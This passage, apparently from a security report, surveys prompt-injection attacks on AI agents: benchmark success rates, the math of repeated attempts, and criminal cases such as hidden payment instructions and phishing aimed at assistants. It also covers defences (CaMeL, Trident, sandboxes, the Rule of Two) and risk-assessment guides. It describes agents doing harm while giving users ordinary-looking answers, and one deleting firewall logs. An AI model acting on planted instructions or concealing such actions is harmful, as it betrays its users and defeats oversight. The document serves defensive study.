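Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with injections succeeding within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases. Most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without filters for prompt injection but with Anthropic's general misuse filters. The other models ran as their companies offer them to the public, possibly with their own safeguards. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark, because those attacks were often tailored to them.

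The same system card includes harder tests, most of which use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it unchanged against the new models. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attacker | Injection filters off | Injection filters on |
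|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Shade | 9.3%; 31 of 40 | 2.1%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | A stronger version of Shade, with longer and more varied training | 56.9%; 38 of 40 | 12.8%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | Shade, optimised on the test cases | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Fixed attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

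Anthropic considers the coding tests much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker rarely knows the exact task or gets 200 chances at it. But the tests also show that attacks can succeed more often than they did in the competition, whose rates Dziemian and colleagues describe as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 91% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any in the competition.

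Resistance to injected instructions has improved quickly on some tasks. VentureBeat reported that in February, 17.8% of single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 seven months later was 0.07%, although the attacks may have differed.

These figures do not cover the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor on 9 November, and the comparison with other companies predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The security vendor PromptArmor has tested one Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. In *FrontierBreach*, the firm says that its attacks sometimes succeeded and that it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks did.

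OpenAI instead reports a robustness score, in which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the score in its title to OpenAI and gives 99.99% for direct attacks. A score of 97.13% means that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. This figure is not a sound basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against Claude Fable 5.1, because a company can get a low attack success rate if its test attacks are weak. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only against known attacks that arrived through connectors to outside services.

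### Low rates and repeated attempts

The earlier formula for several entry points also gives the chance that at least one of many independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
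| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger to a single target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

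The gap is larger in the coding test with filters on. If attempts were independent, a 2.05% success rate per attempt would produce at least one success in about 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts. Shade succeeded at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios (45%). Its successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios, and it failed all 200 times in many others, so an attacker who has failed 100 times on a task is probably facing a hard one.

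A low success rate is less of a problem for an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim. If the attacker sends the same email to 10,000 mailboxes, each with an agent that has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, ten agents will obey on average. That average holds even if agents on the same model tend to obey or refuse together.

An attacker who plants one instruction on a popular web page can expose a company to many attempts, because each visit by one of the company's agents is another attempt. But every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attack and block the sender or the page.

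### What filters add

Anthropic's injection filters inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Against the stronger version of Shade, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded on Claude Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The filters helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the attack success rate from 19.5% to 15.8%.

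For the browsing test, Anthropic also turned on auto mode, which adds a filter that can block dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in that test. But the attacks were developed on an older model, so the result does not show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who had studied it. In 2025 tests, attackers who adapted to the defences defeated most published filters.

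Anthropic's cybersecurity filter can make injected instructions more likely to succeed, because when it flags a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

This does not prove that Claude Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter controlled which requests reached it and may have removed the most dangerous ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch made no difference. But a company that tested only the newer model would have missed the weakness. It needs to test the whole product, including any model that a filter redirects requests to.

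### Criminal use in 2026

Real attackers now use indirect prompt injection. In July, the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that another security firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant.

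Attackers also target the tools that defenders use. A Russia-aligned group put an injection into a malicious script to interfere with AI systems that analyse code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The injection would succeed if it caused a defender to miss or misjudge the script.

These discoveries are evidence of attempts. A hidden payment instruction causes a loss only if an agent that can make payments reads and follows it. To confirm a loss, investigators would need a record of the payment and a way to trace it to the page. Finding the page is much easier, which is one reason public reports contain more attempts than losses.

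Cross writes that IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. That average does not show how many breaches occurred, and prompt injection includes direct as well as indirect attacks. The postmark-mcp theft does not count as a successful injection, because it deceived no model.

Companies without criminal aims have also used prompt injection. To combat abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Its statement confirms that it sent the prompts to real agents, but not that the agents handed over any data.

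Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. The competition participants produced thousands of cases in which an agent did something harmful and then gave its user an ordinary-looking answer. A company checking its own agents for such an attack has to search their tool call records, since the answers may not reveal the attack.

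## CaMeL and other designs that limit the damage

Neither training nor filters can guarantee that a model will refuse a planted instruction. Some designs therefore assume that attacks will sometimes succeed, and they limit what a deceived model can do. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, which splits an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's results by name, for example as "summary 1", but never sees their contents.

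Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in this proposal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is unchanged.

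CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks a policy before every action.

### An invoice, step by step

Suppose an employee uploads a supplier's invoice and asks an assistant to email the amount and due date to Maria in accounts. The invoice contains an instruction for the assistant to send the supplier a list of competitors' prices.

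| Step | What happens | What the unwanted instruction can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount and date, email them to Maria | Nothing, because this model never reads the invoice |
| 2 | The interpreter opens the invoice and tags its text as coming from the supplier | Nothing, because no model has read it yet |
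| 3 | The quarantined model reads the text and has to return one number and one date | Make the model return a wrong number or date |
| 4 | The interpreter gives both values the invoice's tag | Nothing |
| 5 | The interpreter checks that the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, here the company directory, and sends the email | Nothing, because the address did not come from the invoice |

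The price list is safe because the program has no step that opens it, and the quarantined model cannot add one.

The tags matter if the employee instead asks the assistant to send a confirmation to the address on the invoice. That address keeps the invoice's tag after the quarantined model extracts it. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses to send the confirmation or asks the employee first. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, also treats an address taken from an untrusted email as untrusted.

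According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, each policy is a small function that receives the proposed action, its details and their tags, and allows or denies the action. A policy can also use the record of permitted readers, for example to keep an internal document from going to an outside address.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the planning model's, so it can be a smaller and cheaper model. Willison notes that it could run on the user's computer. The company that provides the planning model would then never see the user's documents.

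### What CaMeL does not cover

In the example, Maria may still receive a wrong amount. CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it cannot check whether the content is true. If the employee asks for a summary of a report, the summary can repeat false statements from the report, or describe a product favourably because the report contained an instruction to do so. The interpreter would still deliver that summary, because the employee asked for it.

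False content can also influence which part of a plan the agent carries out. A program might pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and schedule the payment otherwise, so a false due date could trigger an early payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and tests it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement led an agent to a malicious site. The researchers added two defences, one that compared the screen with the page's code and one that consulted another model, but attacks got past both.

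The planning model also relies on the tool descriptions to write the program, so a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration could change the plan itself. CaMeL would not have detected the extra line in postmark-mcp either, because that server copied each email after receiving a legitimate call.

The interpreter's tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a payment to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" only if the invoice mentions a deadline. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the value stays "normal" and may keep its trusted label, even though the invoice determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified this weakness, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL inherits it.

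Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### The cost in completed tasks, time and money

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. An orchestrator divided each task among specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

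The researchers had not set any policies, so these losses came from the separation alone. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the agent could not add it. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the error. The planning model also needs the format of a tool's output in advance, so the researchers added those formats to the tool descriptions.

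Policies can further reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a design called ELBA, in which an agent can still use tools after reading untrusted text, but only those the text's labels allow. Without policies, ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL, and with them it completed roughly twice as many.

Screen-based agents are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before every action. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each program never ran.

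They report that their design retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 62 of the 109 tasks the model had apparently solved without protection. A task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan, the agent completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. A user would need a reliable way to pick the right plan to reach 57%.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version based on Fides, a related design that calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

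*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) measured the cost of planning 1,091 harmless web-browsing tasks with a design that isolates the planner from untrusted page content. Isolation roughly doubled the cost of a task, but the median increase was only $0.0023. The delay may matter more to users, because each page element the planner had to examine added about 2.6 seconds to planning. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that use only prompts or filters.

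### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security with current language models. They recommend building agents for specific tasks and ensuring that any untrusted text an agent reads cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that do this.

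| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developer did not foresee | Nothing, if it is in the data rather than the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing course after seeing a result | Alter the details of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
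| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; another step combines the answers | Tasks that do not divide neatly by document | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text without tools | Plans that depend on the meaning of that text | Falsify the values the second model returns |
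| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps the program did not anticipate | Falsify values or text within the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the details of the prompt | Influence the search made before the removal |

CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with tags and policies added. The last pattern mainly protects against text in the user's own prompt, including anything pasted from elsewhere.

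Map-reduce suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be wrongly included, which its author could also have achieved with a fake invoice, but they cannot make the agent open or send other files.

A similar design for recruitment reduces each résumé to fixed fields, such as years of experience. Hidden text in a résumé could then exaggerate that applicant's experience but could not discredit a rival. The recruiter would have to accept summaries built from a template or do without summaries.

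A fixed plan provides little protection if the planned tools are powerful. An agent that commits to searching for files and moving them could still move confidential files to a shared drive. The strictest design for a coding agent shows it only a formal description of outside code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This would remove most planted instructions, but also the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

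### Keeping labels across handovers

CaMeL was designed for one agent. Its protection can fail when one agent passes text to another, even if both use CaMeL correctly. This happened in the test where a messaging agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering" because text that one agent has tagged as untrusted reaches the next agent's planning model as a trusted request.

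Multi-CaMeL divides every handover between agents into two parts. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and anything derived from a tool's output travels separately, with its tags. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool-derived data. For example, a messaging agent would receive an instruction to send the attached summary to Julie on Slack, but its planning model would never see the summary.

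| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion of the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The 0.0% is weak evidence by itself because the attacks came from AgentDojo. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that simple checks on tools' inputs and outputs achieved perfect security on AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks, partly because the attacks were weak. The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that planted text cannot reach the next agent's instructions, provided the interpreter tracks that text correctly.

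That argument applies only to systems in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that share a memory or talk to each other freely. ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another during a task, so it is less clear where such a system should separate instructions from data.

Tracking is also harder without an interpreter. *APEX* (2026) points out that a label then has to survive the model's summarising and rephrasing. If an agent reads a supplier's offer and three internal reports and writes one paragraph, no simple program can identify which sentence came from the supplier. The safe choice is to mark the whole paragraph as untrusted. But if every later agent does the same, nearly everything in the pipeline is soon marked untrusted, and a strict policy blocks most of the work.

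*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests combining such labels with signed records of who delegated each task. The labels can stop untrusted data from reaching a dangerous tool, and the records let a company reject actions that no person authorised and trace the rest.

### Credentials, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Labels depend on software that may have bugs, so each agent also needs limits that still apply if the labels fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less wherever possible. In a pipeline, this requires separate credentials for each agent. An agent without access to payments can still ask the payment agent to pay, so the payment agent also needs an independent check like the one Safin and colleagues tested.

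A sandbox reduces some agents' usefulness much more than others'. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an agent that analyses a database to remain just as useful when its code runs in a sandbox with only the necessary connections. A sandbox that allows only trusted documentation and code would seriously restrict a coding agent. Neither sandbox checks the agent's answers, so the database agent could still reveal confidential figures in a chart.

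Limits on outgoing traffic can be more precise if the agent has a plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which gives each branch of a plan its own list of permitted destinations and tools. Nothing the agent reads later can extend the list. A branch for closing a cookie notice would not need permission to visit an unfamiliar site, so the fake notice could not send the agent to one. If the plan needs a sensitive detail that no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. The user therefore faces more questions at the start and may not know the answers yet.

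### Work that cannot be planned in advance

The main objection to strict separation is that people often want an agent to find out what needs doing. A checkout page may require the agent to log in first, and the login may require a code from an email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind, involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, each with at least one helpful instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow. The table shows how many tasks agents completed when nobody attacked them. Progent and DRIFT are more flexible defences that can adjust an agent's permissions during a task.

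| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

Li and colleagues argue that earlier tests hid this problem. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can score well by never allowing changes.

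The researchers chose only tasks that require replanning, so CaMeL's score of zero shows what the design cannot do, but not how often that would matter in ordinary work. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, although a real product could ask when its plan ran out. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own design, which cannot support a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says.

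One reply is that many tasks are more predictable than they look. A planner can prepare for a cookie notice without knowing whether one will appear. Foerster and colleagues found that better planning models completed more tasks, and they expect separation to reduce performance less as models improve. Planning ahead helps with foreseeable obstacles, but not with a boss's email, which could ask for anything.

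Other designs let untrusted text influence the plan within limits. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies labels to browser agents, reports average completion rates of 92.0% to 98.7% on tasks that depend on data. There were only 15 such tasks, and at least some seem to have required choosing an action based on a value, which is easier than working out a new list of jobs from an email.

*Trident* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the plan depends on the content of untrusted data. In its example, a manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and several requests, and an employee asks the agent to take care of them and pay from the team's account. The planning model cannot read the email, but it can send a quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice or which of three approved suppliers sent it. It can change its plan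 after each answer.

Trident measures this influence in bits. A question with *k* possible answers uses log₂ *k* bits, so the yes-or-no question uses 1 bit and the choice of supplier about 1.58. Together, the two questions have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations of answers. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals about whether a step succeeded. With everything else held constant, an attacker who controls the email can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

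A budget of 20 bits already allows more than a million courses of action, so Trident also checks every action against rules that no model can change. The bank account has to come from the company's supplier records, so a false account number in the email is useless. The amount comes from the email, but the rules cap it at $5,000. A dishonest caterer could still overcharge up to that cap.

In tests with four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions Trident referred for approval. The tests used a new set of 45 tasks, many of which depended on what the agent read. The researchers set the budgets too high to take effect in these runs, so the completion rates do not show how much work a tight budget would prevent.

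Trident works best when the user's request specifies a detail such as the supplier or the account. If an employee says only "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish the employee's wishes from an attacker's. The employee would have to read the email and approve the unusual steps, which means doing some of the work the agent was supposed to do.

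## How organisations assess the risk

Before a company can decide where to apply these limits, it has to know which agents it runs, what each one can access and which can assign tasks to other agents. Government agencies published two guides to the subject in 2026, and security groups and companies have proposed several other methods. These are good for finding dangerous connections between agents but much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is, and there is little evidence that they prevent incidents.

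### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate was one of six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom that wrote the first guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guide sorts the risks into five groups and gives a scenario for each.

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker who compromises a minor tool can change contracts and approve payments |
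| Design and configuration | The system checks access only at start-up, or too little separates one agent from another | A compromised scheduling component lets an attacker move from support tickets to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows a harmful request | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs, because an insider asked it to |
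| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one then selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment that turns out wrong, and their scattered logs do not explain why |

The groups overlap. The patching agent appears under behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system. A company that saw this as a behaviour problem might rewrite the agent's instructions, which would make another deletion less likely, while taking away its access to the logs would make it impossible.

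Most of the advice is established security practice applied to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, the least access its task needs, and credentials that expire when the job is done. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person.

The tests on combined checks cast doubt on a recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, with a person joining them only when the stakes are high. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, as the two judges in Yang's experiment did. A fixed rule, such as a spending cap, would probably add more protection than a second agent, although someone has to write and update it.

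### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The second guide is the NSA's information sheet on MCP, published in May 2026. Its main advice for pipelines is to treat every output as "untrusted input to the next phase of the pipeline", even one from a component the company has already vetted. In the financial pipeline, the analysis agent's software would have to check the retrieval agent's summary as strictly as it would check an email from a stranger.

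The NSA suggests checking the length of each output, scanning it for forbidden keywords, limiting the rate of messages and adding application-specific rules. These checks cannot reliably recognise an instruction written in ordinary prose, and the NSA warns that security proxies built for MCP are still at an early stage. Treating outputs as untrusted is more useful for deciding what they may trigger. If a company does not trust a summary, that summary alone should never be enough to release a payment.

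The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of the protocol, so some of its criticisms predate the revision of 28 July 2026. The table compares those criticisms with the Model Context Protocol's list of changes and its *Authorization* (2026), the part of the new specification that covers access to servers.

| The NSA's criticism in May 2026 | Position since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The protocol does not tie a session to an identity, so an attacker may reuse a stolen one | Overtaken, because the protocol no longer has sessions; handles need similar care |
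| Servers can query their clients, which reverses the usual direction | Largely overtaken, because a server can ask for something only in reply to a client's request |
| Authorisation is optional | Still true |
| The protocol does not manage the lifetime of access tokens | Partly addressed by guidance on refreshing tokens |
| A server can change its abilities without fresh approval | The list of changes contains no new rule on this |
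| Developers decide what to log | Still true; the revision deprecates MCP's own logging feature but documents a way to trace a request across systems |

Mandatory authorisation of this kind would not suit local servers, which take their credentials from the user's computer. Under the specification, developers should not use the web-based procedure for these servers.

Akamai, a company that sells web security services, says the revision eliminates session hijacking, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication. The claim about authentication goes too far while authorisation remains optional. Akamai also warns that attackers could exploit the new features, using interactive panels inside a trusted assistant for phishing and abusing long-running background tasks to disrupt a service.

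According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), that revision of MCP refined authorisation in six ways but introduced no fundamentally new concepts. A company that already manages staff logins with the standards MCP uses can therefore assess this part of MCP with its existing people and tools.

The criticisms that the new release made outdated still apply to any company that has not upgraded. On the day of the release, the Agentic AI Foundation wrote that most enterprises were running the November 2025 version. An assessor therefore has to record which version each client and server uses.

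### Methods for finding the weak points

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published one list for agents and another for MCP. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists ten risks, ranging from the hijacking of an agent's goal to agents that go rogue. The MCP list, still in beta, includes two problems that are easy to overlook: missing audit records and "shadow" servers, which staff run without the company's approval.

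Ken Huang's threat-modelling framework MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents. The assessor looks for threats within each layer and between layers.

Other methods focus on connections or on the course of an attack. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis, which searches for dangerous routes through an agent's tools. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the powers an agent may combine. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into seven stages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for an Australian government department, sets out a framework for agents that deal with other organisations' agents.

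| Method | What the assessor puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent list | A description of the agent system | The risks on the list that apply |
| OWASP's MCP list | The company's servers, credentials and logs | Gaps in the protection of those servers |
| MAESTRO | The parts of the system, sorted into layers | Threats within and between layers |
| Toxic flow analysis | Settings, tools, servers and records of running agents | Routes by which data could leak |
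| Rule of Two | What an agent reads, reaches and can do in one session | Whether it needs supervision |
| Promptware kill chain | A past or imagined attack | Its stages, and the defences that act at each |
| Framework for agents across organisations | Who governs each of the interacting agents | Likely failures, possible controls and who can apply them |

A list can remind a team of risks it would otherwise forget, but its labels can point to the wrong remedy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues place the GitHub MCP case under supply-chain vulnerabilities, which suggests checking the server's origin. The server was genuine, so investigating the supplier would have found nothing wrong. Limiting the credential's access would have prevented the leak.

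Companies can also fill in a checklist without testing anything. Microsoft has published a table comparing its agent governance toolkit with OWASP's MCP list, in which it marks the growth of permissions as covered and the exposure of secrets as partly covered. Customers can see from the table which features are available, but not whether anyone has switched them on or configured them correctly. Microsoft tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors.

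#### Toxic flows

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. No single step has to be malicious. Looking for such flows therefore suits cases like GitHub's, in which every tool worked as intended and the combination caused the leak.

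Snyk, the security company whose research division developed the analysis, says it combines an agent's settings, tools and servers with data from agents in production. The settings can produce a long list of warnings because they show every possible route, including many that no agent would ever take. Production data shows only the routes that agents have already taken.

Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) describes the method as a primary technique for examining agent systems but still rates it "Assess". Thoughtworks called it early-stage in an earlier note. Snyk's definition, like the lethal trifecta, covers only data theft, so it would miss a planted instruction that causes a false payment.

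#### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that if a job needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

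The rule is quick to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two as "safe", including an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things, though such an agent could still deface a public website. The rule as written is more limited and is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

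#### Stages of an attack

The kill chain's structure is based on the analysis of ordinary malware. An attacker gets text into the context window, overcomes the model's restrictions, and explores what the agent can reach. The attacker may then make the attack persistent, send it further instructions and spread it to other systems before achieving the final goal. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers can skip or combine stages, and offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification.

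Its main use is to draw attention to the later stages of an attack. A company that only filters incoming text would see that it has nothing to stop an attack from persisting or spreading. In EchoLeak, for example, the email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again, which Brodt and colleagues count as persistence.

They applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies. None covered all seven stages, and the most any covered was five. According to the summary, at least 21 covered four or more, but the detailed table adds up to 22.

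| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Spread to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

Attacks in the sample became more elaborate, but the researchers chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks attract more attention. The table therefore does not show how common such attacks are. The number of stages also does not measure the harm, since an agent that can make payments may lose a lot of money in an attack with few stages.

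#### Agents that belong to someone else

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, for example on a shared marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

A company can apply different remedies in each tier. If one of its own agents passes on planted instructions, the company can change that agent's tools or messages. It cannot change a supplier's agent, though a contract or the marketplace's rules may require the supplier to act. On the open internet, the company can only verify and contain what it receives. The framework lists possible controls without prescribing any, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost. This makes it adaptable but leaves the hardest decisions to the company.

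### Assessing a procurement system

In the agencies' scenario for privilege risks, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

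The agencies do not say which tool or which other agents the company uses, so the table shows an invented system of five agents and one outside tool.

| Component | Its own access | Outsiders' text it may receive | What it can set to work | Ways out and actions that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency tool, run by another firm | None in the company's systems | Not applicable | The procurement agent, through its results | The other firm sees whatever a call contains |
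| Mail agent | Read the suppliers' mailbox | Emails and attachments | The procurement agent, through its summaries | None |
| Procurement agent | Read budgets; approve orders; send email | Mail summaries; the currency tool's results | The contract and payment agents | Emails; calls to the currency tool; orders that suppliers have accepted |
| Contract agent | Read contracts; edit contracts | Requests based on emails; clauses that suppliers wrote | None, because it replies only "done" or "failed" | Edits, unless the company keeps earlier versions |
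| Payment agent | Read invoices; make payments | Requests based on emails; invoices | The reporting agent, through payment notes in the ledger | Payments |
| Reporting agent | Read the ledger; write internal reports | Payment notes copied from invoices | None | None |

The first column is the inventory, which has to include the servers actually running as well as those the company has approved. The Agentic AI Foundation says most of the enterprise platform teams it spoke to had found that developers connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone could ask about them. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unknown servers. Scans will miss many local servers, which may not use the network, so the company also has to inspect the settings of the host applications on employees' computers.

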